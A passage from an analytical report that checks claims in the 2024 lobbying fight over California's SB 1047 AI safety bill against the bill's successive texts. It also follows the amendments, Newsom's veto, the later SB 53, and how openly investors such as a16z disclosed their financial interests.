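In its August reply, a16z also made a better argument against the clause. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But he worried that officers would have to swear to vague estimates, such as the likely magnitude of a harm, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a severe but unlikely outcome. Lawyers would then tell startups to list every conceivable risk, he argued, and the state would learn very little from the certificates.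 He cited research on financial reporting that found analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much.

That is a fair criticism, and Brookings reported that some people also feared an ambitious prosecutor. But it concerns what officers would fear, not what the law would punish, because a bad judgement call about which risks to include is not a knowing falsehood. The final text still required officers to sign a statement of compliance, but no longer under penalty of perjury. Brookings doubted that this change made much practical difference, since prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges.

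Wiener was also wrong when he told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings, the bill at that time would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and only the final amendments removed that power. Even the final text allowed suits over an imminent threat.

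a16z was therefore right that the bill created new civil liability, although Wiener was right that people can already sue a developer of any size whose model harms them. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That may be so for a customer whose software loses him money, but the victims of a biological weapon wouldn't have a contract with the developer.

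### Did developers have to prove that a model could not cause harm?

Opponents said developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no use of their model would cause a catastrophe. Fei-Fei Li said developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model". These claims concern the bill's standard of care.

The claim comes closest to the truth for the spring drafts of the bill. Under those drafts, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining in advance that its model was safe. The California Legislature called this a "positive safety determination" on 8 April and had renamed it a "limited duty exemption" by 16 April. To qualify, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for changes that other people might make later. That standard was very demanding, because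 testers find only the capabilities they look for.

A developer who couldn't meet the test for an exemption was still free to build the model. It had to follow the ordinary duties, and it had to hold off only if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers needed something like proof only to get an exemption, not to train a model.

On 5 June, lawmakers replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance" and added the sentence about certainty that the Caltech researchers' letter contradicted. Two weeks later they removed the exemption. Claims made after 5 June that the bill required developers to "prove" or "guarantee" safety were wrong.

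The word "certify" is partly accurate, because an officer did have to certify something. But under the 3 July text, the certificate had to include an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough, which would be unnecessary if the bill required a guarantee of safety.

Li's phrase "every possible use" was also too broad. The duty concerned critical harms, so a developer had the difficult task of considering how people might modify its model to cause a catastrophe, but didn't have to predict whether students would cheat with it or someone would use it to write libel.

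In a16z's reply, Ramaswamy quoted the sentence about certainty and complained that it told developers what the standard was not, but not what it was. His complaint had merit. Brookings agreed that "reasonable assurance" was less established than "reasonable care", which courts have interpreted for hundreds of years. In the final text, lawmakers also listed what a court should consider: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

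### Would the "kill switch" have ended open-source AI?

In his July letter, Wiener quoted opponents as saying that the shutdown and safety-testing duties "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Li said that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. On 2 August, a16z wrote that the shutdown duty applied to "all covered models, whether in the control of the developer or not".

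Brookings found that the clause's wording was ambiguous when Li spoke. The 16 May text required a developer to be able to stop every copy on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without saying that this person had to be the developer. On 5 June, lawmakers narrowed this to the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. They also added an exemption for models obtained under a license open to anyone, which MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described as a response to open-source supporters' worries.

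Then, on 20 June, they rewrote the definition as a list, in which the limit about control applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model". The committee's summary of the new definition omits the license exemption. On 1 July, Wiener told the firms that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, but the text had stated that limit more clearly before the 20 June rewrite.

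Wiener was right on one reading of the bill. The bill counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, so a copy that a stranger had downloaded was a derivative outside the developer's control, and the developer had no duty to shut it down. "A covered model" would then refer only to the developer's original. This seems the more natural reading, because otherwise the limit on derivatives would have no effect on unmodified copies. The committee's analysts understood the bill this way and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

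But a company deciding whether to publish a model that cost $100 million would want more certainty than a natural reading of the bill gives. a16z and Wiener were both too confident, a16z in calling his interpretation inaccurate and Wiener in calling the text clear. Wiener repeated his claim on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), telling US Representative Zoe Lofgren that "the bill is clear" on this point. The final amendments settled the question later that month.

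a16z made two further arguments about the shutdown duty. One was that every model would need a kill switch, since the duty began before training and a developer couldn't know beforehand whether its model would be covered. This is wrong, because developers budget for computing power in advance, and the bill told them to estimate the cost as of the start of training. A startup with $5 million to spend knows that it won't reach $100 million. The other was that hackers could exploit a kill switch. They might, if a developer built one into the model itself. But the bill required only the ability to stop a model from operating, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can do that by turning them off.

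Opponents had a stronger case on the rest of the bill, which made it legally riskier to publish the weights of a very capable model. According to Brookings, committed people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer who published weights therefore could not rely much on safeguards to prevent a critical harm, and a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model was a failure to take reasonable care. Brookings added that existing negligence law might already lead to the same result.

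Whether that burden is good depends on how dangerous such models are. The burden would not have applied to the open models of the time. Wiener wrote in July that nobody had publicly released a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

### Could companies escape by leaving California?

Y Combinator wrote in its letter that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written" and that this gave companies "a massive incentive" to leave. In August, a16z also said that developers could avoid the bill's burdens by moving out of state. Wiener told Lofgren, as he had told the firms, that doing business in California was enough for the bill to apply.

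SB 1047 defined a "developer" as a "person" who trains a covered model, and a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body. Neither definition mentioned where the person is or does business. Y Combinator was therefore wrong to say that the bill "as written" did not apply to developers outside California. a16z was right that the bill lacked the words Wiener relied on about doing business in California.

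Whether SB 1047 applied to a company outside California would have depended on general legal principles. Ramaswamy pointed to the presumption that a state's laws apply only within its borders. Suppose a company in Texas trains a covered model there and sells access to it in San Francisco. A California court would probably apply the rules on release, since the company is offering the model to Californians. It might hesitate to apply the duties that came before training, since that work would all have been done in Texas. Moving might therefore have freed a company from part of the bill, but to be sure of avoiding all of it, the company would have had to give up its Californian customers.

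a16z's own example fits this better than it fits the claim about moving. Ramaswamy noted that Apple and Meta had announced they would hold back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Neither company had to be European for those rules to matter to it, and what they gave up was customers, not an address.

Claims about how many companies SB 1047 would have driven out of California are forecasts. Ramaswamy answered Wiener's point about San Francisco's recovery with figures from an industry report. California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. These figures undercut Wiener's optimistic account, but they are weak evidence of how a handful of AI companies would have responded to one law, because they cover the whole technology industry and a state can lose jobs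 for many reasons besides regulation.

### Did the bill cover startups?

Wiener told the firms that startups "aren't covered by the bill", but a16z told him that the bill "applies to startups because of its arbitrary and shifting threshold". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the requirements would "expose new model developers to severe penalties". Y Combinator wrote that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", possibly including Google's search algorithm.

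Y Combinator's version of the claim was plainly false by late June, because the bill excluded software that didn't meet its computing and cost tests, however a court defined AI. The same tests answer a16z's complaint that the bill's definition of AI was vague enough to include ordinary tools.

SB 1047 had no exemption for startups, so it would have covered any that spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model, and some startups could afford that. a16z wrote that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above the threshold, on the evidence that many had *raised* more than $100 million from investors. But the bill counted only the computing power for a single model, and a startup also has to pay its staff, run experiments and train more than one version. Wiener's "not startups" was too broad, but he was right about nearly all of them.

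It is harder to say how the bill treated startups that modified someone else's model. a16z disputed Wiener's statement that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, because "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". Brookings listed this claim among the misrepresentations of the bill and said a16z had misconstrued the definition of a developer.

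a16z was right about cost. Under the text in print on 2 August, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP created a new covered model, with no minimum cost. Brookings summarized the bill with a $10 million minimum, which legislators added only after a16z's letter. The committee's analysts had made the same simplification as Wiener when they wrote that the requirements only affected models costing over $100 million.

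But a16z drew the much broader and false conclusion that the law would reach "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". It based this on the bill's mention of "covered model derivatives", such as lightly modified copies, for which the bill set no threshold. However, the bill put its duties on developers, and a person became a developer only by training or fine-tuning with enough computing power. Somebody who made a derivative with less than that had no duties under the bill, while the original model's developer had to consider derivatives. a16z itself quoted the 3×10^25 threshold in its next paragraph.

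### A startup with $2 million

Suppose a startup spends $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model. The assumptions most favorable to a16z's argument are that SB 1047 covers the original model and that its developer trained it with just over 10^26 FLOP for just over $100 million. At that price, $1 buys about 10^18 FLOP, so the startup's $2 million buys about 2×10^24 FLOP.

| Text in print | How the startup compares with the threshold | Does the startup have duties? |
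|---|---|---|
| 16 May | There is no fine-tuning threshold | No, and the original developer keeps its own |
| 5 June | 2% of the original computing power, against 25% | No |
| 20 June and 3 July | 2×10^24 FLOP, against 3×10^25 | No, but it could if computing became 15 times cheaper |
| 22 August and 3 September | 2×10^24 FLOP, against 3×10^25, and $2 million, against $10 million | No, however cheap computing becomes |

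The startup faces no legal risk under the bill at any stage. None of the open models available in the summer of 2024 was covered, so the bill would not have applied if the startup had picked one of them.

The May text was still badly drafted, though it was the original developer who had reason to complain. Brookings pointed out that it let a developer alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. Even if a company spent more on changing an open model than its creators had spent on building it, the creators would still have been responsible for the result. Companies that publish their models were right to object. Lawmakers responded with the 25% rule in June and then with the fixed threshold.

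The third row shows what a16z got right. Reaching 3×10^25 FLOP would have cost about $30 million at the example's price, more than most startups could afford. But a threshold measured only in computing power gets cheaper to cross every year. If the price of computing halved every two years, a $2 million project would reach it in about eight years. The bill also let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, change the threshold from 2027, and did not prohibit lowering it. The $10 million minimum removed both problems.

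The argument that cheaper computing would bring many startups under the bill also fails for models that a company trains from scratch. The bill set a $100 million minimum training cost for these models, which rose with inflation. When computing gets cheaper, a company needs more of it to spend $100 million, so falling prices would have taken models out of the bill. The minimum was already in the bill when Ramaswamy called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. He cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and compared the thresholds to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone.

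In the August amendment, lawmakers also added the $10 million figure to the definition of a derivative, so a copy fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 FLOP counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a version that a startup fine-tuned for $2 million would be neither a covered model nor a derivative of one, and the original developer's duties might not extend to it. This was probably a drafting mistake, and it favored the bill's opponents.

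### a16z's count of models

a16z argued that the bill would soon cover "dramatically more models". As evidence, it quoted the fine-tuning threshold and said that "at least three existing models" already exceeded it, up from none 16 months earlier. In a footnote, it named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and said that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably exceeded the threshold too.

The comparison is a mistake because the footnote's figures are for the total computing power used to train each model from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26 FLOP. The 3×10^25 threshold applied only to the extra computing power used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and none of the three models was made that way.

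The correct number was almost certainly zero, because a developer could cross the fine-tuning threshold only by starting from a covered model, and according to Wiener, nobody had released one. A company might have had an unreleased one, but a16z didn't suggest that.

a16z also reported that the number of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP had grown from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023. That level is a thousand times below the threshold for training and 300 times below the one for fine-tuning, so the growth says little about how many models the bill would have covered.

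Its other statistic, that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, was more relevant. At that rate, a company that had used 3×10^25 FLOP in 2024 would pass 10^26 within about a year. a16z could therefore fairly have said that the bill, which covered no released model that summer, would soon cover several. But this growth would have brought in companies like the three in the footnote, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

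## Did those who made the SB 1047 claims correct them, and did the claims matter?

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered nearly all of the criticisms in Wiener's July letter, under seven headings and with 42 footnotes. This was a fuller response than Andreessen gave Patel, and more than many lobbying campaigns would have offered.

### What a16z conceded, and what it left out

The letter is less impressive as a correction. Ramaswamy accepted in half a sentence that perjury requires purposeful conduct, and used the other half to dispute the exact legal term. The concession was also easy for his firm to make, since it contradicted Y Combinator's claim about jail and not a16z's own. He didn't mention that Y Combinator had been wrong.

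Ramaswamy also defended a slightly different statement from the one Wiener had attacked. Wiener had quoted a16z's warning about liability "on model developers", but Ramaswamy quoted it as "on startups and their founders". a16z may have published both versions, but the one about startups is harder to defend, because very few startups could have afforded a covered model. He also repeated the firm's earlier claims about startups, the kill switch and the ease of leaving California.

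Ramaswamy didn't address a16z's claim, which Lovely quotes, that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes, even though his letter quotes the sentence in the bill that contradicts it. Wiener's letter hadn't listed that claim, but Wiener had asked both firms for detailed proposals and had pointed out more than once that the largest developers had already promised to do the safety testing. Ramaswamy offered further talks and urged him to reconsider the perjury clause, but he proposed no wording and didn't mention the promises.

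### Three new legal arguments

Ramaswamy's first new argument was that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it interfered with trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over that trade, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden it too heavily. Ramaswamy wrote that the bill's burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil".

Under the test Ramaswamy cited, from a 1970 case, a burden must be "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, but he left out "clearly". He also cited a 2023 case in which most Supreme Court justices endorsed the test, but didn't mention that California won. The pork industry had challenged the state's ban on selling meat from closely confined pigs. His claim that the bill had no benefits also depended on the danger being negligible, which was the main point in dispute. In the same letter, he argued that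 the bill didn't reach developers outside California, which makes it harder to see how it burdened other states so much. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but these arguments can't both be right.

His second argument was that the bill might be unconstitutionally vague, especially because it carried criminal penalties. That worry was reasonable at the time but became weaker two weeks later, when legislators removed the penalty of perjury.

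The third claim was that the bill was unnecessary, since federal law already punishes people who build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Andreessen had made the same point in his essay. But those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions before an attack. Ramaswamy himself, arguing that the bill created new liability, wrote that existing law holds developers liable only to a limited extent. If so, existing law left the gap Wiener wanted to fill.

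Some of his practical complaints were better. He warned that competitors could get confidential safety reports through a public records request, and that businesses could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the attorney general obtained an order to shut it down or delete it.

### Did anyone else issue a correction?

Lovely and Gandhi, who criticized the claims, mention no correction by Y Combinator, Li, Fortune, the Chamber of Progress or the stopsb1047.com campaign. Neither does *Setting the Record Straight* or Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, published a year later. A correction could still exist, since Y Combinator could have written privately to Wiener or to the founders who signed its letter, Fortune could have added a note to Li's article, and the campaign could have edited its website without announcing it.

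These claims didn't all call for the same response. Y Combinator's jail claim was plainly false, and it came from an organization that founders trust for advice, so a correction mattered most there. Li was commenting on ambiguous wording and had no error to retract, though after the final amendments it would have helped readers if she or Fortune had noted that the legislature had settled the question. According to Transformer, stopsb1047.com claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", which is a forecast that no document can refute. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the Chamber of Progress accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies", which is a poor description of a bill about weapons and cyberattacks but too vague to correct.

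Fortune's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) had at least described Wiener's rebuttal three weeks before Li's article appeared. But it also repeated without challenge Wiener's mistaken statement that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. Lovely, another supporter of the bill, wrote that it "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'", which overlooks the stricter test for an exemption in the spring drafts.

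### How the claims spread

In Lovely's account, a16z started the misleading statements, and more reputable people and organizations then repeated them: first Li, then members of Congress, then former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and finally OpenAI. The documents support the later steps in this account much better than the earlier ones.

Li's company had received investment from a16z, and in the Fortune article that CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* quotes, she used the phrase "little tech", a16z's name for the startups it says it lobbies for. Neither fact shows that she took the kill-switch argument from a16z. A computer scientist who cares about open models could have found that problem by reading the bill.

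The evidence about Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, is a little stronger. Lofgren (2024) wrote to Wiener on 7 August, five days after a16z did. Both letters cite the same article in The Verge about Meta withholding a model from Europe, and both warn that businesses might lose a model they had built on. But the article was about a major company and nearly three weeks old, so plenty of people had seen it. The warnings also differ, since a16z feared an order obtained by the attorney general, while Lofgren feared that developers would "pull the plug" themselves. She cited neither a16z nor Li.

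Investors were only one of many groups that could reach Lofgren. In a later letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that their views came from years of committee work and fifteen hearings, and that their staff constantly talked to academics, civil society, companies, open-source developers and "venture capital". Academic researchers at several Californian universities, who also worried about open-source releases, had signed their own statement against the bill, summarized in CalChamber (2024). KQED reported that the bill's opponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Pelosi and Representative Ro Khanna, but that wording doesn't establish who contacted whom.

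At least one of Lofgren's claims seems not to have come from a16z's letter. She wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance that "does not yet exist" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Ramaswamy had complained that the field lacked standard tests, but he didn't mention NIST. Gandhi, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, said Lofgren was wrong on both points, because the bill didn't require companies to follow the guidance and NIST had published guidance in July. Wiener was more careful, and acknowledged that the July document was a detailed draft.

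In a letter on 15 August, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Pelosi also opposed it, calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported SB 1047, quotes an article that says both the letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li. Lovely reports that OpenAI then wrote a letter that cited the opposition of Pelosi and the representatives and made few arguments of its own.

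By that stage, people, including trade groups, were repeating that others opposed the bill more than any particular claim about it. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cites the representatives' letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites Lofgren and Khanna, and Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) mentions Pelosi, the congressional delegation and "national AI leaders". Someone in the governor's office might have counted these as separate judgments of the bill, although several relied on one another.

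Lofgren came closest to a correction among the politicians. After Wiener disputed her description of the shutdown duty, she and Eshoo wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly on 19 August, leaving out the kill switch and praising the recent amendments. They put more weight on other arguments, such as the point that developers in another state could still publish a dangerous model and Californians could download it. That is a better objection than the kill switch, though Lofgren didn't say she had withdrawn the earlier one. Pelosi, speaking to KQED after the amendments, repeated that the bill was ill-informed.

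### Did the claims change the bill?

Wiener announced major amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained them in an overview. Several correspond to opponents' criticisms.

| Criticism | What changed in August | Reason the sponsor gave |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail (Y Combinator), or officers would fear prosecution (a16z) | The penalty of perjury went | The new statements would fall under existing law on false documents |
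| Developers would have to guarantee safety, or "reasonable assurance" was undefined (a16z) | "Reasonable care" replaced it | It is the most common standard in existing liability law |
| The kill switch would end open source (Li) | The shutdown duty covered only models the developer controls | None in the overview |
| The attorney general could have a model shut down or deleted (a16z) | The bill no longer named those remedies | To match existing law on injunctions |
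| Fine-tuning had no minimum cost (a16z) | A $10 million minimum | To protect open source |

The overlap is striking, but Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers in general. Wiener said that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down' California's*. He had little reason to thank a16z in public, and its letter may have helped. But Anthropic, the only company he is known to have credited, had asked for changes and did not campaign against the bill.

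Several of the criticisms also had both a false version and a fair one. Legislators may have removed the perjury clause in response to founders whom Y Combinator had frightened, or to a16z's fairer point that officers would have to swear to guesses. The removal does not show which, because they would have made the same change in either case.

The amendments didn't satisfy most opponents. A coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), acknowledges that the bill's supporters had adopted changes "in good faith" but insists that regulating model development was the fundamental problem. If so, the threat of jail was never the coalition's main objection.

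The votes are a rough measure of the campaign's effect on legislators. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, as Goldman reported, and passed the amended version 29–9 in August, according to Astral Codex Ten. Opposition grew even though the amended bill was weaker. The campaign probably contributed to that, but Pelosi, OpenAI or senators' own second thoughts may have too, and the bill still passed easily.

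### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities.

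Newsom's veto message didn't mention perjury, jail, kill switches, open source or startups. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", contrary to what Lofgren had told him.

The closest Newsom came to a disputed claim was saying that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This slightly resembles Y Combinator's warning about "pedestrian software", but Newsom limited it to large systems, and he was right that the bill drew no distinction by use. The wording is still misleading, because the bill required developers to test a model for its ability to cause critical harm and gave them no separate duty for each ordinary task.

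Newsom's message has more in common with the opponents' fair arguments. Y Combinator had objected that a computing threshold might not capture the risks of future models, a concern Wiener said he could understand. Lofgren had complained that the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she welcomed the veto and said that rules should rest on "empirical data". Newsom may have taken these points from them, but both are common in debates about regulation, and he names no source in his message.

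Astral Codex Ten thought the reasons in Newsom's veto message were insincere, because nobody on either side had wanted the bill to cover small models as well. The blog suspected that Ron Conway, an investor and major donor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election, mattered more, and that a16z was only one of several powerful opponents. This account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side, but if it is right, the veto depended on who knew the governor, and false claims about perjury or kill switches had little to do with it.

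The claims could still have mattered indirectly, by making the opposition look broader and so making a veto easier to defend. Li's reputation survived the dispute. According to the California State Senate, she was one of the leaders of a working group on frontier models that Newsom set up after the veto. That shows he respected her as a researcher, but not whether her article influenced him.

### How a16z remembers the fight

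Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had fought SB 1047 most visibly, said at a Fortune event in December 2024, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation." He explained that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias. He added that he had been driving the conversation on SB 1047, and he hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on.

This unusual admission is also the best evidence from inside a16z that the firm shaped the debate, though an investor may be inclined to take credit for a victory. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) quotes no correction of the firm's claims. Casado still made the fair objection that holding developers liable departed from 30 to 40 years of software policy, but he allowed that it might "maybe" be worth doing for AI.

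Eight months later, Casado discussed AI policy on a16z's podcast with Anjney Midha, another partner. According to the notes for *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), "doomerism" had captured the debate and people had wrongly compared open-source AI to nuclear weapons, but policy then turned toward building. The notes list "bad legislation" as a topic without naming SB 1047, so a reader can't tell from them which bill the partners meant or what they now think was wrong with it.

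### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025, state legislators introduced narrower bills. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When the legislature passed it that June, Midha attacked it on X as another state bill that would hurt America while its adversaries raced ahead. The website stopsb1047.com had made the same argument about China the year before against SB 1047, which would have imposed much heavier duties.

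In California, Wiener's SB 53 protected whistleblowers and required large developers to publish their safety policies. It left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, and legislators dropped independent audits shortly before the final votes. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

Transformer reported that opponents had changed their complaints to fit the new bill, SB 53. In 2024, a16z, Y Combinator and the Chamber of Progress had warned about liability and, misleadingly, about jail. Industry lobbyists now said that SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws.

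These arguments weren't entirely new, since Ramaswamy had written in August 2024 that SB 1047 would raise compliance costs, expose confidential information and burden trade between states. The claims about jail and the kill switch had disappeared along with the provisions they described, and the lobbyists fell back on objections that were easier to defend. Some of these could still be answered. For example, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, though developers and the state may disagree about what counts as a trade secret.

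Transformer had also heard that lobbyists were making these arguments mostly in Wiener's office, and less in public articles. Wiener could question them there, but nobody outside the room could check their claims against the text of the bill, as people had done with Y Combinator's letter.

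## Did the commentators disclose their financial interests?

Wiener presumably knew whom the lobbyists in his office worked for when they argued against SB 53, but people who read an opinion article or see a political advertisement often don't know who stands to gain from it.

An author can be more or less open about a financial interest. It may be only **findable**, so that a reader who thought to look could discover it in a register, a filing or a news report. The author can state it **generally**, by telling readers what business he is in. Or he can state it **beside the claim**, by naming the interest where he argues for something that affects it.

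Suppose a brewery owner writes a newspaper article against a beer tax. If only the company register connects her to the brewery, her interest is findable. If the newspaper introduces her as someone in the drinks trade, it has disclosed her interest in general terms. If she writes that the tax would cost her brewery $200,000 a year, she has disclosed her interest beside the claim, and readers can judge how much the money might sway her.

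### The essay, the manifesto and the footer

People who read *Why AI Will Save the World* on a16z's website almost certainly knew that an investor wrote it. The page had the firm's name, a menu link to its portfolio, and a closing paragraph in which Andreessen says that he and his firm are thrilled to back AI engineers. That counts as a general disclosure. Ben Thompson took the interest for granted when he interviewed Andreessen for Stratechery that month. He said he mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not "to talk one's book", meaning to argue in public for whatever would raise the value of their investments.

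Andreessen doesn't say how many AI companies a16z had invested in or which of his proposals would help them. He wants no regulatory barriers to open source, but he doesn't mention that he had sat since 2008 on the board of Facebook, now Meta, whose models were becoming the basis for much open-source work. He also says he had "a front row seat" to the social media battles over content rules, but not that he was on the board of a company those rules affected. Readers who knew this could have better judged how much he had seen and how his position might have shaped his view.

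Andreessen is stricter about other people's financial interests than his own. He writes that AI safety experts are paid to be doomers and that "their statements should be processed appropriately", and he says anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster AI panic is probably a Bootlegger. Alan Jacobs objected that Andreessen gets paid more the more AI succeeds and never examines his own motives. In Andreessen's defense, he also advises readers to watch what people do and ignore what they say, and his own words and investments are at least consistent.

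a16z does mention its investments in the footer, though mostly to protect itself. Under the 2023 essay, it warned that some information came "from portfolio companies of funds managed by a16z", that it had not verified this information independently, and that it made "no representations about the current or enduring accuracy" of it. That tells readers where some of the facts may have come from. It doesn't tell them that a16z makes money if those companies do well.

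In the same footer, a16z says that the views are the author's, not the firm's. But a January 2024 copy of a16z's AI page has the essay at the top of a list introduced with the words "this is our vision for the AI-enabled future".

The current footer is longer, and the same text appears under Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and under the reissued podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen. Grosser's blacked-out copy shows that in 2023 the manifesto's footer already mentioned the firm's investments. The footer now links to a list where readers can find most of a16z's investments, but the list omits companies that have not given the firm permission to name them.

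The footer explicitly admits a financial interest in only one passage, which concerns cryptocurrency. There a16z says that when it invests in a token project, it "is acting in its own financial interest" and not necessarily in the interest of other token holders. The footer has no similar sentence about AI. The reason is probably legal, since members of the public buy the same tokens and might claim that a16z misled them, whereas few can buy shares in a young AI company. Still, the cryptocurrency passage suggests that a16z could write a similar disclosure about AI. And because the same footer appears under every post, readers can't tell from it which arguments it applies to.

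Andreessen doesn't mention his own holdings in the manifesto. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he writes that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic". An investor's interest could still be large, though some readers may conclude from this figure that it is too small to matter. If AI created $5 trillion of value, 2% would be $100 billion, and the few firms that had backed the right companies would share a lot of it.

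### a16z's letter and the claim to speak for Little Tech

In its letter to Wiener of 2 August 2024, a16z (2024) was more open than Andreessen had been. On the first page, Ramaswamy wrote that the firm manages funds with investments in "nearly 100 AI development firms" and is a leading investor in startups and open-source developers. He presented this as a credential, saying it gave the firm "keen insight" into the technology. The disclosure is still general, but the number makes it more useful than a footer.

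He disclosed an interest alongside one claim. When he argued that startups could easily exceed the bill's $100 million threshold, he wrote that several companies funded by a16z had raised more than that. The argument was weak, but a reader could see that a16z knew these companies and would lose if the bill covered them.

He was less open about two bigger companies. According to Transformer, a16z and Y Combinator own stakes in OpenAI. In a footnote, Ramaswamy cites an article about OpenAI's expected $5 billion loss as evidence that even well-funded startups have little left over for lawyers, but he doesn't mention a16z's stake there. Later he uses Meta's decision to withhold AI models from the European Union to show that companies will abandon a heavily regulated market, but he doesn't mention there that a founder of his firm sat on Meta's board.

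Those ties complicate the claim to speak for Little Tech. In June 2024, the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported on mounting pressure in the Assembly against a bill for models that cost $100 million or more. Ramaswamy's three examples of models the bill would soon cover came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. So the first companies affected would probably have included OpenAI, which a16z partly owned, and Meta, which Andreessen helped to oversee.

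a16z's stake in OpenAI doesn't mean that it opposed SB 1047 on OpenAI's behalf. If regulation protects big companies from small ones, as Andreessen believes, the bill would have been good for OpenAI, and a16z was arguing against the interests of a company it had invested in. Transformer instead thought the bill targeted big companies, in which case a16z's opposition served its investment in OpenAI as well as its startups. OpenAI also opposed the bill, which fits Transformer's account better. Readers can't weigh the two accounts if they don't know about the stake.

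Lobbyists have little to lose by stating their interests. The National Venture Capital Association made its interest clear in the first sentence of its letter asking Newsom for a veto (NVCA, 2024), where it said that it represented hundreds of venture-capital firms and the companies they had invested in. It then described how such firms invest other people's money in startups.

The form letter on stopsb1047.com was at the other extreme. Legislators received it under the name of a constituent who probably had no stake in any AI company, but the text came from a16z, which had stakes in nearly a hundred. Unless the letter named a16z, a legislator could learn this only by recognizing the text or coming across the website, so the interest was findable at best. But campaigns of every kind use form letters, legislative staff soon learn to spot them, and the voters who sent this one presumably agreed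 with it.

California also requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they tried to influence, but they don't have to divide the total between the bills. Readers can therefore learn that a company lobbied on SB 1047, but not how much it spent doing so, and any precise sum quoted for the campaign against that bill is an estimate.

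### Li's article in Fortune

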